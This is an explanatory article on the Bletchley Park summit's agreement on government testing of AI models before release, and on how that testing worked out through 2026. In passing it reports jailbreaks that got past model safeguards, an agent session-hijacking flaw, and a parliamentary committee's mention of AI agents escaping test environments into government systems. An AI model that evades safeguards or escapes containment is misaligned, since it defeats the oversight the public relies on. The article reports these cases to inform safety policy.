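# The second day of the Bletchley Park AI summit: the agreement on testing models before release and Yoshua Bengio's "State of the Science" report

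## What happened at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023?

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

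On the second day the UK, as chair, announced two agreements. Under the first, governments would take part in testing the most advanced AI models before companies released them. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed it. Under the second, countries would support an international scientific report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of such models. The EU and 29 countries, including China, backed the report. China did not join the testing agreement.

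### Frontier AI, and why governments wanted to test it

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks, such as writing, translating and programming. The summit used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable of these models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) defines the term to cover models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. The models that count as frontier AI therefore change over time. In 2023 they included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, which newer models have long since surpassed.

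An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially of abilities that could cause serious harm, or of how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model the questions that someone making a biological weapon would need answered, and have specialists judge whether the replies would help a novice. They might give it some software and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully. Such tests are necessary because a model develops its abilities during training, without engineers programming each one. The countries at Bletchley accepted that these abilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

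Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. The timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

In 2023 developers did most of this work themselves. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, so it has a motive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. It also lacks much of what a state knows about weapons programmes and hostile hackers.

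### What existed before the summit

In June 2023, Sunak had already announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The government had put £100 million into an expert taskforce, later known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the access was meant to help it build better evaluations. "Priority" access did not have to come before release, however, and a week later The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

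In July the White House obtained a longer set of voluntary commitments. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, the first of which is to internal and external red-teaming. The companies agreed to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, whether a model could copy itself, and bias and discrimination. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and to publish reports on major new models.

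Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies agreed to draw on independent experts, but each would design its own testing. The text mentions no outside auditor, a gap that AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted the day the commitments were announced. So Sunak exaggerated slightly when he said in November that only the developers had tested new models, though the developers did still control the tests. By then, 15 companies had made voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

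Two more measures came out on 30 October, two days before the summit. The first was from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part. The G7 called its work on AI the Hiroshima process, after the Japanese city where its leaders had met that year. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and called on companies to commit to the code. The code, titled *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, provided "voluntary guidance".

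The second was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the only one of these measures with legal force. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, powerful models with possible security risks (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report how they protected their models from theft and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, this meant reporting the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons or software attacks, influence events, or replicate itself. The requirement provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

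The order gave the US government a right to see test results but not to test models itself. So when the delegates arrived at Bletchley, no government in these arrangements could insist on examining an unreleased model. The UK came closest, but its access depended on the goodwill of three companies. President Trump revoked the US order on 20 January 2025, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

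### A broad first day and a narrow second

The two days were meant to be quite different, according to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The first had eight roundtables with mixed groups of officials, executives and researchers. Four covered risks: deliberate misuse, sudden leaps in ability, loss of human control, and damage to society through, for example, election disruption and bias. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about these risks.

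Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended, and the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a confirmed organisation. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued that day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to cooperate on the risks. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

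Under the programme, Sunak was to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on the second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) previewed two sessions. In the first, senior representatives of the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations would discuss priorities for the next five years, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. In the second, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and other companies would join, along with some academics and civil society groups, to discuss state-backed testing of models before release.

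Chinese representatives were not included in the second day's talks, as Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters. Journalists asked Sunak why China had not been invited to discuss testing. He defended the partial invitation as part of Britain's policy of engaging with China where possible while guarding against risks. He said that he had wanted China to attend and to sign the Declaration, and that it had done both.

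Other ministers met in parallel roundtables, some of them under Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that one of these roundtables called for countries to nominate members to the scientific report's advisory panel. It lists only the chairs, so it is unclear whether a Chinese official was present, but China is among the countries that agreed to support the report.

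### Sunak's closing speech and the two institutes

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed four achievements for the two days. The first was the Declaration, which he described as the first international statement on the nature of the risks. The second was the "State of the Science" report, an idea he said he took from how governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The third was an agreement that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The fourth was that South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits the following year. South Korea's took place in 2024, but France's was delayed until 2025.

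The two agreements had different parties. He said "the whole international community" had agreed on the report, while the testing agreement was between "like-minded governments and AI companies".

Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's "privileged access" to their models. According to the UK Government's summary, companies at the summit committed to work with the new British institute so that it could test their frontier models before deployment, and to work with other countries' institutes too.

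That institute was AISI, the AI Safety Institute, which the UK launched the same day and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Sunak had set out his plans for it a week earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate models, became the institute and kept Ian Hogarth as its chair, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute's first job was to prepare testing procedures for the powerful models that officials expected in 2024, including open-source ones. It would have priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers, and it began with partnerships with its American counterpart and the government of Singapore.

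The American announcement had come a day earlier, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in London for the summit. In a speech at the US embassy on 1 November, she said she would join Sunak's meeting the next day (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). On the same visit she announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use" (quoted in MeriTalk, *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

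The American and British institutes had different tasks at the start, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The American institute was to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical steps for evaluation and mitigation, which could then support rules across federal agencies. The British institute was to examine and test new kinds of AI itself and share what it learned. Frank called the British mission "in some respects, bolder".

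### Who backed which agreement

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the testing session, lists the members of the testing group. The government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) lists the supporters of Bengio's report.

| | Testing statement | State of the Science report |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | The same ten, plus Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |
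| European Union | Yes | Yes |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI | None |

The report's list is the Declaration's list plus Mexico. The ten companies belong to nine corporate groups, because Google owns Google DeepMind. The ten do not include every company at the summit. The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed Samsung and Sony among the confirmed guests, but neither is one of the ten.

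Sunak did not define "like-minded". The closest phrase in the testing statement is "governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which describes the partners a government might work with on tests. In practice the group was the G7 and the EU (listed in Crouse (2023), *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*), plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. These are the United States and countries with close security or technology ties to it. India, Brazil and Switzerland were at the summit but outside the group, so democracy was not the criterion. Members did not need a frontier developer at home either, since the ten companies came from only three countries: Google DeepMind from the UK, Mistral AI from France and the rest from the United States.

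The members were not equally committed to the agreement, which Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called non-binding. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK Government's press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute. Singapore went further than most and agreed to build evaluation tools with the institute.

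China's absence from the testing plan is harder to reconcile with the rest of Sunak's speech. He had defended inviting China by arguing that a serious safety strategy must begin by engaging all the leading AI powers. He did engage China on the Declaration and the report, but the testing plan included neither Chinese developers nor the Chinese government, the only government with authority over them.

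## What did governments and companies agree about testing?

The main written record of the testing agreement is a statement that the UK issued as chair of the session. In it, the leaders of the countries and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of AI models. Most of the text uses similarly cautious verbs, such as "acknowledged" and "noted" for participants and "plan" for governments. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model or any government to test one.

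### The testing statement, clause by clause

Under the statement, developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests on their own models, being transparent, and having technical means to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Businesses that deploy the models and people who use them share responsibility for using them safely.

Governments are responsible for the overall rules on AI in their countries, including standards. They also recognise an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed within their countries. An external evaluation is one done by someone outside the company. That could be a private laboratory, so the clause does not commit any government to do the testing itself. The clause also applies only in accordance with each country's existing laws, so it gives no government a new power to demand a model.

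This clause gives the main role to the government of the country where a company develops the model. That government could work with others where appropriate. Eight of the ten companies were American, so the main role fell to the US government for most frontier models. Britain could claim it only for Google DeepMind, which has an American owner, and the statement has no rule for models that a company develops in more than one country. The clause is "without prejudice" to governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, so a country that only uses a model keeps its existing powers but gains no new ones.

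The tests should take place before and after release and check for harmful capabilities, especially in national security, public safety and areas where AI could do significant harm to society. The statement gives no more detail, but the AI Safety Institute (2024) later chose four subjects for its evaluations: misuse, particularly for chemical and biological harm and cyber-attacks; effects on society; systems that act with little supervision; and the strength of a model's safeguards.

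Governments plan to share evaluation results with other countries where a model will be deployed, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also plan to invest in their own testing capability, "depending on their circumstances", to exchange staff and to do joint research. They will work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards. Without shared methods, countries would find it hard to rely on each other's results, because they might have measured different things.

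The only item with a date is AISI's first milestone, which was to have its evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. This was a task for Britain and did not oblige any company to supply a model.

### What the statement leaves out

The statement carries no signatures. The UK listed the participants in the opening sentence, including ten companies, but later accounts disagreed about how many companies had taken part. Infosecurity Magazine reported that countries had "signed an agreement" and counted eight companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, counted nine in *Third progress report* (2024), perhaps because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one. At the time, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

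The statement also does not specify how long before release testers should receive a model, or whether they should get its weights, a version without safeguards, or only the interface that customers use. These details largely determine what a test can find. Testers who have a few days with the customer version may miss a dangerous ability that they would find with several weeks and an unrestricted version.

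The statement also does not precisely define the models it covers. It refers to "frontier AI" and "the next generation", and Axios noted the next day that it was not clear which models governments would test, or when. AISI did not have the capacity to evaluate every model, so it selected models by estimating their risk, based on how much computing power went into training them and how accessible they were likely to be.

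Finally, the statement includes no procedure for responding if a test reveals a danger. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, welcomed the agreement. He told PoliticsHome that a government that found something dangerous would have to act, "but the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

### Did the companies promise anything?

The UK published three other accounts of the session the same day, and they differ on how much the companies had agreed to. In his closing speech, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement", but said it was based on "a series of principles". The deeper "privileged access" he also welcomed seems to extend the pledges that three of the companies had made in June. The UK Government press release announced a "plan" for testing, with a role for governments. It quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario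 Amodei of Anthropic, who both praised the new institute but did not promise it a model.

The Chair's summary contains the strongest wording. In it, the UK Government wrote that companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing", in addition to their commitment to let AISI test models before deployment. The summary refers readers to the testing statement for details of the testing plan, but that statement contains neither promise.

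This difference became important in 2024, when critics accused OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies of breaking a promise to give AISI early access to their models. *RobertM's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asked what the companies had promised. At first RobertM found only an ambiguous remark by Sunak, who had a motive to exaggerate his success. The published plan, which RobertM found later, appeared to include no "affirmative commitments by the named companies" to let AISI test their models before release. RobertM thought that critics should hold companies only to promises they had made, because otherwise companies would have less reason to keep their promises.

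Some replies were less sceptical. One person remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including AISI staff, that the companies had made such commitments. Another argued that the companies must have known that people in government believed the promise had been made, and should have corrected them if it had not. Others replied that a company would find this hard to do while still negotiating the terms, or without embarrassing the prime minister.

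RobertM's description fits the testing statement, but the Chair's summary is evidence against the broader conclusion that the companies promised nothing. The government also kept saying for months that the companies had agreed to testing. It used almost the same words a week after the summit, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In December, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan told MPs that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow pre-deployment testing, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

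These statements all come from the British government, which wanted credit for the agreement, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their wording also varied. The executive summary of *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 6 February 2024, said that developers had "committed to sharing the most powerful AI models with governments for testing". The body of the paper made a weaker claim, that governments and companies had agreed that both had "a crucial role to play". Three days later, the AI Safety Institute wrote only that companies had agreed to work with governments "to collaborate on testing".

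The companies had agreed in principle to voluntary testing without knowing what it would involve. In February 2024, people familiar with the tests told the Financial Times that the companies wanted to know how long testing would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault, as Gale (2024) reported in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Sources close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged them to change or delay a product because of the results.

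The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, also suggests that the companies had not settled the matter of access at Bletchley. It says the government "will seek" access for AISI from the companies that had earlier pledged it to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In January 2025 the government was still working to secure access agreements with developers, according to the law firm Wiggin.

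The companies therefore probably agreed that governments would test their next models, but left the terms for later. A company that then refused AISI any access before release would have gone against the agreement as the government recorded it, but one that gave late or limited access would not have broken any published term.

### A hypothetical case: an American model in Britain

If an American company is about to release a new model in Britain, the testing statement makes the company responsible for testing it. The American government, as the home government, should see that somebody outside the company tests it too. AISI might take part as a partner of the Americans, or test the model separately if the company honoured the commitment recorded in the Chair's summary. But the testing statement itself gives Britain no right to examine the model before release. After release, AISI could test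 the version that customers use, as it did with several publicly available models in April 2024.

The American government would plan to share the outcome of the external evaluation with Britain, because the company was going to deploy the model there. It could still hold back anything it thought unsafe or inappropriate to share. The two governments later agreed in more detail how their institutes would cooperate. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises their memorandum of April 2024. The public might learn little, since the testing statement contains no commitment to publish results and AISI planned to release only "a select portion" of its own.

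Only the company could stop the release, unless one of the governments had the power to do so under another law. AISI's evaluations are not pass-or-fail tests, and its founding paper rules out any responsibility for release decisions. Under plans the UK government published in February 2024, if AISI found a dangerous ability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with other parts of the government.

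In Parliament in April 2024, Clark asked Donelan whether AISI had received the new models that companies were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement, but that the choice of models was commercially sensitive. On the changes, she said that "where risks are found, we expect relevant action to be taken" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

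### The stronger ideas that the summit put off

The Chair's summary lists "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and agreed to return to at later summits. Several participants suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Another proposal was to reverse the burden of proof in certain circumstances, so that governments would presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, and the model would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. Governments could apply this rule to existing models, or only to models that reached a certain level of ability.

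Participants also discussed a proposal for governments to test models earlier, including at the start of training, and how to forecast a model's abilities before training began. Earlier testing would address a weakness of testing just before release, when a company has already paid for training and may have announced a launch date. They also discussed limits on how often a system could "fail or surprise" and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, and debated whether the openness of open-source models justified the extra risks.

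At his closing press conference, Sunak said that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", as LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported. But he thought that legislation would take too long, and that governments first needed evidence from testing to know what to legislate for. In December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a British law takes about a year to pass and that the next models would arrive within six months.

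The problem with waiting was that much of the evidence had to come from tests that companies could refuse. Richard Marles's warning that voluntary commitments needed more accountability applied here too. By February 2024 the government itself acknowledged that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and made a case for future binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

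At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to weaker versions of some of the postponed ideas. They promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They also agreed to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate, and to share details they could not publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines how those two commitments fit together. Both were voluntary, and neither gave governments the power, discussed at Bletchley, to test a model during training.

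The British government promised in January 2025 to put AISI on a statutory footing, but with the role of leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers, as quoted by Wiggin. That October, an MP asked ministers to assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing mandatory. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, answered that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

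## Have governments been able to test models before release?

Governments have tested some models before release, but only when the developer agreed. AISI and its American counterpart have both examined unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and AISI has had some early access to Google DeepMind's. AISI's access can also depend on the American government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them.

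### A slow start in 2024

In February 2024 companies were still asking AISI for details of its tests. Two months later, most had not let it begin testing. Politico reported on 18 April that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given AISI access to them. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without AISI testing them first. Google DeepMind had gone furthest, letting AISI test its Gemini models before their full release.

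Most of this came from unnamed people close to the matter, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke on the record. He said Anthropic was working with AISI on how government testing might function, and called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The British government would not discuss particular models. Politico's story was consistent with Michelle Donelan's assurance to Parliament that month, since early access to Gemini alone would have made her answer accurate.

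In May the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee announced its last report before the general election in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, and addressed the conclusions to whoever won. The committee confirmed that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. It wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and considered a refusal to be "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley. The testing statement alone would not support such a strict reading.

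AISI published its first results the same month, for five models it identified only by code names. The models were already public, so these were not pre-deployment tests. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

In June, Anthropic became the first company to make a pre-deployment test public. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it said that AISI had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with the US institute. In August, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. In September, OpenAI gave both institutes an early research version of o1-preview, its first model to work through problems at length before answering.

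### What a joint test found

The two institutes tested the full version of o1 together before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. They gave it tasks in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set of tasks from the American institute contained 40 public cyber-security challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best of the earlier models. It solved every challenge that any of the others had solved and three more, all involving cryptography. Otherwise, its abilities were broadly similar to those of the earlier models.

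The institutes described the testing period as limited and their findings as preliminary, because more time and resources might have changed the conclusions. They did not judge whether o1 was safe to release. They published the results on 18 December, nearly two weeks after customers received the model.

The institutes had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar way that autumn, and had also examined its safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that anyone could find online. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published this finding in November. The tests gave companies and governments useful information, but a model did not have to pass them before it was released.

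### Deeper access, and a dispute over Gemini

By 2025 some testers were getting much more than the version that customers use. In September OpenAI said it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports on weaknesses. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found them in the released product, after using its early access to learn how the system worked.

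Google's record was harder to establish. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, but did not publish a detailed account of its safety testing until the following month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The signatories asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to state which government bodies and other outsiders had tested each model, and when.

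Google told TIME that its models went through rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. That would be true even if AISI had received the model after 25 March, which is why the signatories wanted exact dates. A company that can call a public release "experimental" can also claim that it tested a model before deployment, even if millions of people could already use the model when the tests took place.

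In December 2025 AISI reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in about two years. That total includes models tested after release. Governments could test Chinese models only after release, since no Chinese developer had joined the testing agreement. When CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, anyone could already download them.

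The American programme grew in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All three had been at Bletchley two and a half years earlier. CAISI said it had carried out more than 40 evaluations in total. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's, which counts models rather than evaluations.

### Washington asks to go first

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

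On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might find some in American government networks, so officials had reason to want time to fix them.

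A senior administration official gave Politico a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, but it cannot have applied in June 2024, when AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent the results to Washington.

The strongest evidence that AISI missed a model concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

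The evidence of withholding is weaker for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House request to these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had kept from AISI in a month. Neither company confirmed this. No report establishes that OpenAI withheld a model, although the request also covered its models.

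### What the October reversal restored

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could now give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributed the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI.

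Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while the other reports describe a request. If it was a request, Anthropic chose to comply, and OpenAI could have chosen differently. Butcher also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again, but the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI could therefore receive models early again. None of these reports names a model that AISI then tested, or gives a date when it received Mythos 5.1. The decision also remained with the US government, and the White House could reverse it again.

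The 2023 testing statement partly supports the American position, because it gave the home government the main role in external evaluation. But it did not give that government the right to test first or to exclude other governments' testers. The Chair's summary also recorded that the companies had committed to let AISI test their models before deployment, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

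The statement's plan for sharing results would not have helped Britain much either, because it depended on a model being deployed in a country, and Anthropic was not yet offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. A model can still affect a country where nobody is allowed to use it, for example if someone uses it to attack that country's computer networks. The drafters at Bletchley had assumed that the risks would arise where a model was deployed.

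### The case for compulsory testing

The dispute made it harder for ministers to defend relying on goodwill. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* in October that AISI was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) had written to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, according to Butcher, Narayan planned to warn the companies that they could not be left to regulate themselves. But the new legal duty he was due to announce would have required operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, and would not have given AISI access to models.

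On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members praised AISI's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". Cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer does not. The committee thought that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

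The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including a lack of statutory powers for access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. A right to test models would achieve little if nobody could act on the results. The committee also argued on economic grounds that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The MPs thought that recent incidents, in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems, had damaged that trust.

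AISI added to the pressure with a letter whose best-known passages did not ask for new powers. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

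This strengthens the case for letting governments see models early, but it also shows the limits of testing. If the available tests are unreliable, a law requiring companies to submit to them will not by itself make a model safe.

Burnham read out parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister proposed four principles for an international discussion. One was independent verification, in which outside experts would check how developers manage risks and might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, and that some people there were worried and wanted governments to intervene.

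The chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent access to models before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) described a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister. The security services were partly concerned about attackers. In October the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ reportedly told ministers that hostile states and terrorists were a growing threat because they could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Testing before release could give defenders some time to prepare before attackers see a model.

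### Reynolds's case against a British law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on the BBC on 6 December. He argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thought no single country could solve the problem by legislating, because companies develop the most advanced models in the United States and, after a delay, in China. His other main concern was that a British law could restrict access to technology from abroad (Business Quarter (2026), *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). Reynolds said that if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models", it "would be counterproductive" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

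His argument about jurisdiction has some force, and the committee accepted that most leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would work best for products that companies are eager to sell there, but would do little about a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, or about Chinese models that British users can download from abroad.

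The fear of losing access is harder to assess. A company might well decide that the British market was not worth the delay or the risk of handing over an unreleased model, and AISI could then lose the voluntary access it already has. The EU offers some evidence, though its market is much larger. Its AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, mainly to check compliance and investigate serious risks after release. American companies have continued to sell models in the EU, but some have launched products there late, and in 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, citing regulatory uncertainty. Britain might therefore get some products late and others not at all, but a complete withdrawal seems less likely.

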